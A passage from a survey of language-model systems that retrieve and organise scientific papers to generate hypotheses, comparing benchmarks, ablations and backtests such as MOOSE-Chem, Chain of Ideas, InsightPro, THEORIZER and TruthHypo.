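| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 82.2% | 5.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.0% | 91.4% | 7.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.5% | 78.9% | 7.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.9% | 84.7% | 6.70 |
| Small model before training | 28.4% | 45.3% | 4.05 |
| Same model after training on this task | 54.3% | 79.3% | 5.02 |

GPT-5.4 scores nearly two points higher than GPT-4o at combining but only three percentage points higher at choosing papers. Training on the task brought a seven-billion-parameter model nearly to the level of the best commercial model at choosing. All of these models, except the small one before that training, easily find the right neighbourhood, but they pick the right paper within it only about half the time.

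Finding the right paper matters if a similar one is not an adequate substitute. When Yang and Bing replaced the correct inspiration with close substitutes, the trained small model's combining score fell from 5.02 to between 2.78 and 3.37. Part of the drop occurs because the score measures closeness to the published hypothesis, and a different paper naturally leads to a hypothesis further from it.

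Two other 2026 systems try to reach more distant papers. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation Discovery System for Networking Research*, warn that randomly combining ideas from different fields often gives impractical results. Their system follows citations outward from known methods and adds five random links per paper for variety. They measure an idea's practicality by how closely it resembles later papers, a form of backtesting.

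Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani instead have a model state the principle that a paper offers for a particular problem, as in the bone example, and rank papers by how well that principle transfers to the problem. On 240 ResearchBench questions, Llama-3.1-8B with MOOSE-Chem's prompt put 37.1% of the true inspirations in its top three. Training it on such principles raised this to 48.1%. Every method that extracted principles without training did worse than MOOSE-Chem's prompt, at 18.9% to 29.9%, often because the principles became too vague to be useful. The trained method has to write a new principle for every pair of problem and paper, which would take a lot of computation with millions of papers.

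### Keeping the answers out

To stop the model from recalling published hypotheses, Yang and colleagues used only papers that first went online in 2024 and ran GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. Liu and colleagues also used papers from 2024 onward and checked their results on a stricter subset.

This protection expires, because a model with a 2025 cutoff has probably seen the 2024 papers. Liu and colleagues' software extracts the parts of each paper automatically, so anyone can rebuild the test from newer papers. Yang and Bing took their test papers from October 2025 and checked that date against the cutoff of the small models they trained, but commercial models with later cutoffs may have seen those papers.

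Date limits don't keep hints out of the question, because someone has to write it with the finished paper in hand. Yang and colleagues told their annotators to remove such hints. If a paper's advance was to replace barium chloride with barium sulfate, the background could mention the chloride but not the sulfate. Wording that followed this rule less strictly lowered the hit rate slightly, from 83.7% to 80.1%. Yang and colleagues suspect that mentioning the answer made the model treat it as already known.

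### Do all hypotheses come apart this way?

Yang and colleagues claim only that most chemistry hypotheses combine a research background with inspirations from elsewhere. They base this on discussions with chemists and on psychological research that describes creative ideas as links between seemingly unrelated pieces of knowledge. Liu and colleagues extend the claim to the other disciplines in their benchmark, where they automatically split papers into these parts. Five PhD students checked 62 of the results and found no major error in 91.9% of them.

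The claim is hard to refute because Yang and colleagues define inspiration so broadly that almost any hypothesis fits. Inspiration can come from a chance observation or a conversation with a colleague as well as from a paper. But a literature search can supply only the inspirations that someone has written down, so it would miss an odd measurement from last week's experiment.

The existing datasets cannot settle the matter either. Yang and Bing kept a paper only if software judged that its background and inspirations were enough to produce its hypothesis, so the data exclude papers that can't be broken down this way. They also assume that each hypothesis has only one set of inspirations, a simplification they say keeps the mathematics manageable. If several sets could lead to the same hypothesis, the formula would underestimate the chance of reaching it. Yang and colleagues consider another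 simplification, the fixed order of inspirations, fairly harmless in chemistry, but in mathematics a proof may need its lemmas in a particular sequence.

ResearchBench and MOOSE-Star both take their ground-truth inspirations from a paper's citations, which may not be accurate. Yang and Bing defend this by calling a citation the author's explicit acknowledgement of influence. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) asks authors to name their own inspirations, and finds that some cited papers were not inspirations and some inspirations were not cited. Of the cited papers that authors named as inspirations for their main question, only 46.2% were cited in a way that marks them as used or extended.

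### Finding an old link and finding a new one

Yang and colleagues take their hit rates as a sign that language models may already hold useful associations that no scientist has noticed. They cite a 2019 study in which embeddings of words from materials science abstracts predicted useful materials years before their discovery. But the papers behind the hits may also have been obvious candidates, even if they were new to the question. Ruthenium, for example, is a well-known catalyst for adding hydrogen to molecules, so a chemist might have thought of it for deuterium without any search.

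Rediscovery tests also guarantee that the collection being searched contains the right paper, and that collection is usually small. Yang and Bing ran their trained model over a larger collection of 3,035 papers, all of them true inspirations for some test paper. The correct paper ranked 813th on average, compared with about 1,518th in a random order. That average is far from the top three, though a few badly failed searches may inflate it.

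A single attempt at the sequential method also seems to succeed less often than writing the whole hypothesis at once. For hypotheses with three inspirations, Yang and Bing report that a model passed 0.23% of the time when it wrote everything at once. On a single step, the same model chose the right paper 24% of the time and, when given the right paper, combined it acceptably 26% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three is about 0.02%. The advantage of separate steps is that researchers can train each one and a system can retry it, but retrying helps only if there is a way to tell good steps from bad ones, and these experiments use the published paper for that.

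The tests may underrate the systems in other respects. Yang and Bing admit that some of the papers counted as wrong could be valid alternative inspirations. Yang and colleagues add that a proposal is not necessarily bad because it poorly matches the published hypothesis.

A chemist would have to choose which hypotheses to test without knowing the right answer. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o score thousands of hypotheses without showing it the published ones, then ranked them by score. On a scale from 0 (top of the list) to 1 (bottom), the average position was 0.41 for hypotheses built on two true inspirations, 0.47 for those built on one, and 0.52 for those built on none.

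## How papers are condensed and organised before the model uses them

Once a system has chosen its papers, the simplest option is to paste their titles and abstracts into the prompt one after another, as Si and colleagues' agent does. This needs little processing, but a list of abstracts lacks detail and leaves out how the papers relate, such as which one fixed a weakness in another, which two disagree, and which problem is still open.

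*Chain of Ideas* (preprint 2024; conference version Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a flawed proposal from a model that had received an unorganised set of papers. The model suggested combining Graph of Thoughts with GraphGPT, which have compatible-sounding names but are different kinds of method. Graph of Thoughts is a way of prompting a model, while GraphGPT changes the model's weights and relies on a neural network built for graphs.

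Giving a model whole papers avoids the loss of detail, but the text soon exceeds what the model can take in at once. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *InsightPro* that 1,063 papers on one machine learning topic contain 15.9 million tokens, or about 15,000 each. Twenty such papers would contain about 300,000 tokens, more than the 262,144 that two of the models in their experiments could handle in one request. Much of that text would also be repeated background.

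### Chains of papers

Chain of Ideas arranges papers in the order in which a line of research developed:

1. The model writes queries that approach the topic from different angles (three in the main experiments). The top search result for each becomes an anchor paper.
2. To move forward in time, the software looks up the papers that cite the anchor and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the topic and the anchor's abstract. It then repeats the step from the new paper.
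3. To move backward, the model reads the anchor in full and picks the most relevant earlier paper from its references. It stops at a milestone, defined as a paper with over 1,000 citations, or when the chain reaches its maximum length of five.
4. The model extracts the idea from each paper, describes what changed from one to the next, and predicts where the field may go.
5. It writes an idea from that prediction, checks the idea against existing papers, and keeps the best one across the three chains.

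One chain of papers starts with chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning. It continues through methods that sample several lines of reasoning and then branch between them, and ends with Graph of Thoughts, where the branches can merge. The second step in building a chain can find newer papers that cite an older one, which the search loop of Si and colleagues could not do. But this step selects papers by similarity, so a failed replication enters the chain only if it is the closest match.

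Li, Xu and colleagues compared Chain of Ideas with four other automatic systems on 50 AI topics, all running on GPT-4o. Judges chose between pairs of ideas, and their choices gave each system an Elo score. With GPT-4o as the judge, Chain of Ideas led the next best system by 108 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 65% of comparisons. With ten researchers as judges, it led the runner-up, plain RAG, by 56 points, which means winning about 58%. This advantage is modest, and the chain may not account for all of it. Chain of Ideas also checked for novelty and chose among three candidates, while plain RAG only received the retrieved papers.

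A citation does not prove that one paper builds on another, so Vasu, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *HypER*, had Llama-3.1-70B rate each link between medical papers as 0 (irrelevant), 1 (inspired by the earlier paper) or 2 (dependent on its findings). They started with clinical studies from expert-written reviews and looked up the papers that cited each one within two years. They chose one of these using a score weighted 70% on the rating and 30% on citations, then repeated the search from that paper. This produced 379 chains averaging nine papers each.

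The researchers then broke some chains by swapping in irrelevant papers, and trained a small model to detect which chains were broken. It classified about 85% of chains correctly, compared with 56% to 77% before training. It was much worse at identifying the irrelevant papers, with an F1 score of 0.30 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect).

An embedding model trained on medical text gave neighbouring papers an average similarity of 0.988 in sound chains and 0.987 in broken ones. The model apparently rates almost any two papers in this collection as alike, so a better one might separate them more clearly. Still, the result raises doubts about the forward step in Chain of Ideas, which relies on the same kind of score.

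The training improved the hypotheses only slightly, if at all. On sound chains, the trained model's explanations scored 0.327 on an automatic measure of how well they matched the papers, and the untrained model's scored 0.305. This difference is small compared with the spread between examples (0.12 to 0.14). Eighteen of the trained model's 30 hypotheses counted as novel, against 20 of 30 for the untrained model. Both models received the same chains, so the experiment tests the training, not the chain format.

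### Graphs of problems, methods and findings

A knowledge graph can connect papers from separate lines of research, which a single chain cannot. *Graph2Idea* (Li, Tu and Han, 2026) starts from the title and abstract of a target paper, selects 12 related papers, and adds up to three references from each. A language model then turns each title and abstract into triples of two things and the relation between them. Papers on fish oil might yield (fish oil, lowers, blood viscosity) and (Raynaud's syndrome, involves, high blood viscosity). A triple can record the direction of an effect, unlike the word counts in early literature-based discovery.

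The software merges duplicate triples into a graph and selects the ones most relevant to the target paper. It then adds connected triples to form a set of up to 40, and it can build four such sets per target. For each set, the model proposes research directions and then writes an idea for each direction, up to 32 ideas in all.

Li, Tu and Han tested this on 40 papers from a 2024 language-processing conference. Their novelty score is the share of ideas that, according to a judge, retrieved papers don't already cover. Graph2Idea scored 0.52, compared with 0.45 for the best of four rival systems, the agent by Si and colleagues. The judge was DeepSeek-v4-flash, which also generated Graph2Idea's ideas, and no human experts took part.

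In the ablation, Li, Tu and Han gave the model the same literature as ordinary text and kept everything else the same. Novelty was 0.50, so the graph accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.07 lead. With at most 1,280 ideas per version, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Skipping the step that proposes directions lowered novelty more, to 0.47.

### Insights and open problems

InsightPro does most of its condensing in advance. It sorts 256,227 AI papers from 2016 to 2026 into 856 research domains. A language model fills in a card for each paper with its findings, the mechanism behind them, the conditions under which they hold, and supporting quotations. The model is instructed to leave a field empty when the paper does not support an entry.

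The model then merges the cards into two kinds of entry: insights, which explain why and when something works, and problems, which describe obstacles that researchers have reported. When two papers disagree, the entry becomes a conditional statement if their settings explain the difference. Otherwise, it keeps the evidence from both sides. For the Raynaud's trial, this should produce something like "fish oil delays attacks in primary but not secondary Raynaud's". Every entry links to its source papers so that an agent can check it.

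Condensing the 1,063 papers mentioned above produces 191 insights and 175 problems, which total about 116,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of the papers' original length.

To test the database, the InsightPro researchers built a comparison system that generated ideas from raw papers retrieved from the same sources. Two judges, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored how far each idea's mechanism went beyond related papers, on a scale from 0 to 100. Across both judges and four idea-generating models, InsightPro's multi-agent version averaged 51.5, Chain of Ideas about 47, and the raw-paper system 43.4.

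Eight points is a fairly large gap, but the two systems differ in more than how they condense papers. InsightPro's agents also had to search for close prior work and revise any idea that overlapped with it. In the multi-agent version, six agents produced 30 candidates, and a selector kept five. The selection seems to matter little, since the single-agent version scored about 50. The search and revision could matter a lot, because they target what the judges were scoring. The InsightPro researchers acknowledge that they still need a comparison with plain summaries of the same papers, of similar length.

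They also backtested the systems on the contributions of 69 later papers. GPT-6 Astra found a matching mechanism for 19% to 21% of the papers with InsightPro and 11% with raw papers. Claude Opus 5.5 found fewer matches, 7% to 11% with InsightPro and 8% with raw papers. The models that wrote the proposals may have been trained on some of the later papers.

### The Creative AI Researcher

Yu and colleagues report the most detailed ablation of this stage, for their Creative AI Researcher (CAR). This system is unrelated to the paper on ranking search results that also uses the name CAR.

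For each topic, a language model reads the retrieved papers in full and extracts entities, each with a type and a technical description. The types include problems, methods, experiments, results, claims, assumptions and limitations. The model also extracts labelled relations between entities, such as "supports claim" or "fails under". If fewer than 80% of a paper's entities connect to another entity, the model proposes more relations among the entities it has already extracted. The software then merges entities that have the same type and name, ignoring punctuation and capitalisation. The resulting graph stays fixed, and every idea on the topic starts from it.

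An agent explores this graph and develops an idea by adding to it. It has four operators, each with conditions that the software checks:

- **Bisociate** links two unconnected entities through a new concept. The two entities must already be in the graph, and the concept between them must not be.
- **Analogize** takes a relation that holds between one pair of things and applies it to a different pair. Neither member of the first pair may appear in the second.
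- **Explore** adds one new entity and connects it to an existing one.
- **Elaborate** rewrites the description of an entity that the agent has proposed, making it more specific, and can tie it to an entity from the literature.

In one example on unsupervised learning, the agent used bisociate to connect HuBERT, a speech model, with diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The new concept linking them was "latent target diffusion". The agent then drew an analogy about gradual disambiguation, added a rule to keep the steps consistent, and refined that rule.

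Bisociate is the operator that looks most like literature-based discovery, but it does not fit the standard pattern. Under bisociate, the software would reject Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's because the bridging concept, blood viscosity, was already in the literature. The agent might reach the same hypothesis with the analogize operator.

If an operation breaks a rule, the agent gets an error message and tries again. The software rejected 218 of 1,656 attempts, about half of them because the agent had left out a new entity's type or description. The software checks an operation's form, not whether it makes scientific sense.

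Yu and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 on 40 topics, ten each from the computational, physical, life and social sciences. Three other language models scored each idea out of 10 for feasibility and, after comparing it with retrieved papers, for novelty. Each cell gives the score for GPT-5.4, then the score for GLM-5.2.

| System | Literature it used | Novelty | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
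| Single prompt | None | 5.36 / 4.87 | 4.38 / 3.76 |
| The AI Scientist | None | 5.81 / 6.16 | 7.90 / 6.29 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | Its own search | 6.23 / 6.44 | 6.02 / 5.39 |
| Research Ideation Agent | Retrieved papers for about half the ideas | 6.88 / 6.58 | 4.37 / 3.40 |
| Creative AI Researcher | Graph from up to 20 papers | 6.63 / 6.74 | 4.97 / 4.59 |

The row for the Research Ideation Agent, by Si and colleagues, is the most informative because that system drew on the same collection of papers. It uses papers in the plain way, and only for some of its ideas, yet its novelty scores did not differ significantly from those of the graph-based Creative AI Researcher. The Creative AI Researcher's ideas did score 0.60 and 1.19 points higher on feasibility.

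In the ablation, Yu and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time. The table shows how much more novel the full system's ideas were than those of each reduced version. A negative number means the reduced version scored higher.

| Reduced version | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One step, creative processes not mentioned | +0.40 | +0.36 |
| One step, creative processes named in the prompt | +0.31 | +0.20 |
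| Several steps, no operators | −0.02 | +0.37 |
| Relation labels shuffled | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| No checks on operators | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Without bisociate | +0.20 | +0.11 |
| Without analogize | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| Without explore | +0.03 | +0.34 |
| Without elaborate | −0.01 | +0.30 |

None of these differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (the smallest corrected p-value was 0.076). Without correction, nine independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would give at least one false positive about 37% of the time. With only 40 topics, the study could have missed small effects, and working in several steps may well help a little.

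Shuffling the labels on the links had almost no effect on GPT-5.4 and a small effect on GLM-5.2. A larger effect would be expected if the models relied on the labels, since a link labelled "supports claim" could now be labelled "contradicts claim". The models may have inferred the relations from the entity descriptions, which were left unchanged. The judges may also have failed to notice when an idea was based on an incorrect relation.

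All the reduced versions kept the same papers and extracted entities, so the ablation does not isolate the effect of retrieval. It also does not test the graph itself, because no version has the model read those papers as plain text. The graph and operators clearly provide a record, which makes ideas easier to inspect. In an audit of 1,600 ideas, all but one of the 16,820 literature entities they cited had appeared in the agent's logs, although a logged entity may not have influenced the idea that cited it.

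### Extraction errors and lost caveats

Every system in this section relies on a language model to read papers correctly, but the checks on that reading are limited. Yu and colleagues did not compare their extracted entities with expert annotations. Vasu and colleagues checked a sample of 50 link ratings for HypER, and the model agreed with the expert 63% of the time. Some of the disagreements may be between "inspired" and "dependent", either of which keeps the link. But errors add up along a chain. If each link had a 90% chance of being sound, there would be only a 43% chance that all eight links in a chain of nine papers were sound.

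Merging entities by name also leaves synonyms apart, the same problem that hid blood viscosity from Preiss and colleagues' program.

Caveats are easy to lose because they often appear in the body of a paper. A triple such as (fish oil, delays, Raynaud's attacks) is accurate but omits the trial's small size and the lack of benefit in secondary Raynaud's. A hypothesis about patients with secondary disease would then look well supported. Graph2Idea has a "limited by" relation that could record such a caveat, but it uses only titles and abstracts, and it may select the finding for the prompt without the limitation. HypER also uses only abstracts, partly because few medical papers are freely available in full.

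It is probably better to read the full text and record limitations separately, as the Creative AI Researcher always does and InsightPro does when it can get the text. Nobody has yet shown how often the condensed versions keep the papers' caveats. The problems InsightPro lists can also go out of date, since the number of papers behind an entry does not show whether someone has since solved the problem, and its prompt tells agents to check.

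### Ratings by people and results from experiments

Graph2Idea's lead, the Creative AI Researcher's novelty score and InsightPro's lead over raw papers all rest entirely on judgements by language models. Three experts scored 72 ideas for the InsightPro study, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59, about as well as the experts' scores correlated with each other (0.57). This gives some reassurance about GPT-6 Astra as a judge, but none of the 72 ideas came from raw-paper retrieval.

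Organising papers into chains has better support from human ratings than from LLM judges. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-of-Ideas*, ran plain RAG, Chain of Ideas and their own system on the same literature for six AI topics. Their system follows several branches of citations and looks for a gap that recurs across branches, or a method in one branch that could fill a gap in another. Three LLM judges scored Chain of Ideas (5.25 out of 10) about the same as plain RAG (5.21), and the branching system well above both (6.27). Five human researchers scored Chain of Ideas (6.71) and the branching system (6.62) similarly, and both above plain RAG (6.00). With 30 ideas per system, neither ranking is very secure.

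Other evidence comes from running the proposed experiments. *HARPA* (Vasu, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) builds a chain in the same way as HypER, then lists the variables in related papers and the values that researchers have tried, and looks for an untested combination. On a 10-point scale, experts rated its proposals 0.78 points more feasible and 0.85 points better grounded than those of Si and colleagues' system. A separate program successfully ran 20 of 40 HARPA proposals, compared with 11 of 40 from the other system. HARPA's training labels count a run as successful if the program carried out the experiment faithfully, whether or not the hypothesis was right. The chain is also only one stage of HARPA, which receives a description of the program that will run the experiments. That description alone could make its proposals easier to run.

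Yu and colleagues used the same program to implement ideas from the Creative AI Researcher and The AI Scientist-v2. On eight machine learning tasks, the Creative AI Researcher won 75% of its comparisons with other systems and The AI Scientist-v2 won 56%, although their average improvements were nearly equal (0.167 and 0.160). On nine biomedical tasks, the Creative AI Researcher won 65%, The AI Scientist-v2 won 54%, and a human reference won 72%. These scores also depend on whether the program implements the idea it is given. In one task, Yu and colleagues searched 100 saved versions of the code and found no sign of the mechanism the Creative AI Researcher had proposed.

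## What literature adds to what the model already knows

Most of the comparisons so far are between different ways of using papers, so they don't show whether the model would have done as well without them. A language model's training data already include a great deal of published science, and a search may return mostly what the model could have written unaided. The direct test is to give the same model the same task with and without papers, keeping everything else the same.

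Papers could help in three ways. They can supply facts newer than the training data, and facts more exact than the model can reproduce without them. They can also move the model off its default answers, which even an unrelated paper might do, since it changes the model's input.

If retrieval helps mainly by supplying newer facts, a laboratory needs only the last year or so of papers, and each new model reduces that need further. If it helps mainly by supplying exact facts, the laboratory needs the whole corpus. If it helps mainly by nudging the model, a handful of random abstracts would be nearly as good as a careful search.

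In principle, an experiment could separate the three benefits by giving the model no papers, unrelated papers, relevant papers from before its training cutoff, or relevant papers up to today. If 30%, 33%, 40% and 50% of the resulting hypotheses were right, respectively, the nudge would account for 3 percentage points, exact facts for 7 and newer facts for 10. Nobody seems to have tested all four conditions on one task, but several studies make some of these comparisons.

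### Theories with and without papers

*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison. Its system, THEORIZER, writes theories, which are sets of laws with a stated scope and supporting evidence. Each law is a testable claim, so it works as a hypothesis. One law is that tutoring software with several simulated characters, such as a teacher and classmates, engages students more than software with a single character. Its listed exceptions include learners with social anxiety.

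THEORIZER builds a theory in five steps:

1. The user supplies a query, such as a request for a theory of how step-by-step guidance in tutoring software affects learning. The system rewrites it as a literature search.
2. A search tool called PaperFinder returns papers, and the system downloads up to 100 whose full text is free. If it finds too few, it adds relevant papers from the reference lists.
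3. GPT-4.1 designs a form for the query that lists the variables and results that matter. A cheaper model, GPT-5 mini, fills in the form for each paper.
4. GPT-4.1 reads the completed forms and writes theories. If the forms are too long for it, the software keeps a random sample.
5. GPT-4.1 revises each theory to make it more specific and consistent, and to match the evidence to the right claims.

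In the comparison version, GPT-4.1 wrote theories from parametric knowledge alone. Jansen and colleagues ran both versions with two goals, accuracy and novelty, on 100 queries drawn from papers on AI and language processing, which produced 2,856 theories, most with one or two laws. They discarded any law that GPT-4.1 itself classed as already known or close to it.

GPT-4.1's training data end in June 2024. The literature version could also draw on papers from July 2024 to June 2025, and Jansen and colleagues held back July to December 2025 for testing. The supplied papers could therefore add newer facts, add more exact facts and nudge the model all at once, and the design cannot separate these effects.

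### Scoring laws against the next six months

To backtest a law, a language model generated roughly five predictions that should hold if the law were true. For each prediction, it specified what a paper would have to measure to test it and which results would support or contradict it. PaperFinder then looked for papers from the held-back months, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each paper supported the prediction, contradicted it or did not test it.

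If S papers support a prediction and C papers contradict it, its predictive precision is

precision = S / (S + C)

A law's precision is an average over its predictions that at least one paper tested. Recall, in an unusual use of the word, is the share of laws for which a paper tested at least one prediction.

Suppose a law makes five predictions. Three papers support the first and one contradicts it, which gives 3/4 = 0.75. One paper supports the second, which gives 1. Nobody has tested the other three, so they don't count towards precision. The law's precision is (0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.875, and the law counts towards recall. Jansen and colleagues also report recall for single predictions, which for this law would be 2/5 = 0.4.

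The law about simulated characters had a precision of 1.0, but only one of the 14 papers examined contained any evidence. That paper counted as support for two predictions. In it, students reached higher cognitive levels as the number of agents rose to four, and did worse with more than six. One of the predictions was about how the variety of roles affects engagement or social presence. The judge was fairly generous to count the paper as support for it, because the quoted evidence is about the number of agents and cognitive level.

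### Large gains for unusual claims

The table shows the main results. The last four rows are ratings by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Accuracy goal, no papers | Accuracy goal, papers | Novelty goal, no papers | Novelty goal, papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive precision | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Recall (laws) | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Laws that a later paper tested | 515 | 467 | 34 | 121 |
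| Empirical support | 3.9 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Plausibility | 7.1 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Specificity | 5.3 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Novelty | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 6.1 |

Giving the model papers raised precision from 0.34 to 0.61 when the goal was novelty, but only from 0.88 to 0.90 when the goal was accuracy. The second gain was small because the model was already right about most conventional claims.

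This is probably because a conventional claim rests on patterns that appear in many papers, which the model has absorbed in training. An unusual claim has fewer such patterns to support it, so without retrieved papers the model has little basis for judging which unusual claims fit the evidence. A recent result, or a report that an effect disappears under certain conditions, can rule out some that don't.

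A less flattering explanation is that the papers made the unusual laws more similar to work researchers were already doing. Later papers tested 16% of these laws, compared with 4% of those written from memory, which would make sense if they were closer to current research. Laws close to current research are also more likely to be right. Adding papers did not improve novelty ratings under either goal. Jansen and colleagues also compared 100 laws from each version with the roughly 70 papers retrieved for the same query. Under the accuracy goal, the judge found a new effect in 36% of the literature-based laws and 69% of those written from memory. Under the novelty goal, the figures were 90% and 99%. Both explanations are probably partly right.

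Very few of the unusual claims could be checked. The precision of 0.34 is based on 34 laws and 47 papers with relevant experiments, and the 0.61 on 121 laws and 221 papers. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the comparison covers only laws that researchers happened to test within six months. Researchers also tend not to publish negative results, as Jansen and colleagues point out, so contradictions are harder to find than confirmations, which probably inflates all four precision figures.

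GPT-4.1's confidence in the novel laws is a poor substitute for testing them. It estimated that 67% of those written from memory and 76% of those based on papers were true, well above the precision measured in the backtest.

The version with literature cost $0.26 per theory in model fees, nearly seven times the $0.04 for the version without it. Multiplying recall by precision gives a rough share of laws that a later paper tested and supported. Under the novelty goal, this share is about 10% with papers and 1.4% without, also a sevenfold difference. Under the accuracy goal, it is 46% and 40%. On fees alone, then, the papers roughly pay for themselves only when the aim is unusual claims. Fees matter little, though, because even the cheapest experiment costs far more than $0.26.

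Backtesting also favours claims that follow a trend. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash read papers on 50 machine learning topics in two-month batches, update its notes after each batch and propose hypotheses. Later papers matched 5.8% of them, compared with 3.0% when the model received all the papers in one prompt. Hypotheses prompted by several papers that agreed matched later work 3.8% of the time, and those prompted by contradictions only 0.8%, although a judge rated both kinds about equally novel. Backtesting therefore scores hypotheses based on contradictions poorly, even though a contradiction may be the most useful thing a search can find. The study shows the value of reading papers in order, but it had no version without papers for comparison.

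### Papers older than the model's own knowledge

TruthHypo, a benchmark described in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to isolating the effect of exact facts, because its retrieved papers predate the models' training cutoff. Each of its 2,024 questions names two biomedical entities, such as a chemical and a gene, and the model proposes whether the first increases the second, decreases it or has no relation to it. The true links come from articles published from 2024 onwards. Xiong and colleagues removed pairs that earlier papers had linked and kept only links that more than one article reported.

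Each model was tested in four settings: alone, with a knowledge graph, with articles from a BM25 keyword search of PubMed, and with both. The graph supplied chains of known links between the two entities. Both sources stopped before 2023, and the models had learned from data up to 2023, so retrieval could add detail or prompt a model to use what it had already learned, but it could supply very little new information. The table gives the percentage of correct relations, averaged over all questions.

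| Model | Alone | Graph | Literature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2 | 43.7 | 44.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.0 | 60.2 | 54.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.8 | 58.7 | 56.7 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4o | 61.8 | 62.2 | 60.8 | 67.0 |

Adding only literature made both GPT-4o models perform slightly worse. The smallest model did worst when it was given all the information, and Xiong and colleagues suspect that it struggles to combine outside information with its own knowledge. All four models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, and a current model would probably make better use of the same articles.

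The results for GPT-4o also show why it is risky to assume that the benefits of each input add up. Literature alone lowered its score by one point, but adding literature to the graph raised it by nearly five. *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026), a study of what helps models propose mathematical conjectures, makes a general distinction between removing one input from a rich prompt, which measures what it contributes alongside the others, and supplying it alone, which measures whether it is sufficient. The two tests can rank the same inputs differently, so the four-version experiment would need to test some combinations as well.

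Xiong and colleagues also split each model's reasoning into single claims and measured groundedness, the share of claims that the sources supported. On questions about chemicals and genes, giving literature to GPT-4o mini raised the share of its claims that the literature supported from 67% to 76%, but its accuracy fell from 61.3% to 59.8%.

Groundedness was more useful for choosing among hypotheses. With both sources, GPT-4o mini answered 61% of the chemical and gene questions correctly overall, and 73% of those where the sources supported more than 80% of its claims. Choosing the best-grounded of five attempts raised its average accuracy across all questions from 59.9% for a single attempt to 63.4%. In a separate test with open-ended hypotheses, two experts compared 54 pairs and judged the better-grounded hypothesis more likely to be true 59% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected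 by chance.

### Literature combined with observations

Hypotheses can also come from data. In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had language models propose hypotheses from papers, observations, or both, and tested them on five datasets. The tasks included detecting deception and recognising AI-written text. For example, a hypothesis might be that truthful hotel reviews mention more concrete details, and a person or model can then use it to classify new reviews.

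The combined method beat literature alone by 15.75%, a model with a few worked examples by 8.97%, and data alone by 3.37%. Literature alone did worse than a few examples, and adding papers to the data brought only a modest gain. This makes sense for tasks like these, where the examples contain the pattern and published theories may have come from a different setting. The hypotheses also raised human accuracy by 7.44% on detecting deception and 14.19% on detecting AI-generated text. The study appeared in July 2025, so its models are well behind current ones, but the ranking suggests that a system with relevant data should not rely on papers alone.

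### Filtering out off-topic papers

In *DOLPHIN*, Yuan, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested how the quality of a literature search affects the ideas a model generates. Their system, Dolphin, proposes machine learning methods, writes the code and runs the experiments. GPT-4o (August 2024) wrote 20 ideas in each of three conditions and also judged their novelty.

| Condition | Ideas judged novel | Cost per idea |
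|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 8 of 20 | $0.106 |
| Plain retrieval, filtered by topic | 13 of 20 | $0.187 |
| Retrieval filtered by topic and task | 19 of 20 | $0.184 |

In the stricter filter, the model lists the task's inputs and outputs, scores each paper from 1 to 10 on how well it matches them, and discards papers that score below 8. For a project on recognising the category of a 3D shape, plain retrieval selected many papers on neighbouring tasks. The word "detection" appeared 17 times in the titles and abstracts of the selected papers, and "completion" appeared 16 times. After the stricter filter, "detection" appeared 4 times and "completion" did not appear.

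With 20 ideas per condition, the gain from plain retrieval could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 8 and 19 almost certainly is not. It is less clear how the ideas improved. Papers on exactly the same task show the model what others have tried, so it can avoid repeating it. This helps it pass a novelty check but may have little to do with inspiration. It would also explain why a narrow filter helped here, even though Yang and colleagues argue that the papers closest to a problem make poor inspirations.

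Yuan and colleagues ran experiments on ideas from the complete system, and 17 of 120 improved on the starting method. They compared it to a version without retrieval only on novelty, so the comparison cannot show whether the papers made the ideas work better. They also warn that GPT-4o may have known some of the ideas from training.

### When the model receives exactly the right papers

A weak result from retrieval can mean that the search failed or that the model could not use what it found. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark that removes the search step. It gives a model summaries of two earlier "parent" papers and asks it to predict the main insight of a later paper that built on both. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had read the later paper and picked the parents, so the input was close to ideal.

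The benchmark has about 17,000 examples from eight fields, including physics and economics. Gemini 3 Pro scored each prediction from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real insight. A score of 5 or 6 means partial overlap with at least one core mechanism missing or a mismatch in assumptions. On 7,504 test papers, the averages were:

- Gemini 3 Pro: 4.43
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 4.65
- Qwen3-4B, a small open model: 4.75
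- GIANTS-4B, the same small model after training on this task: 5.97

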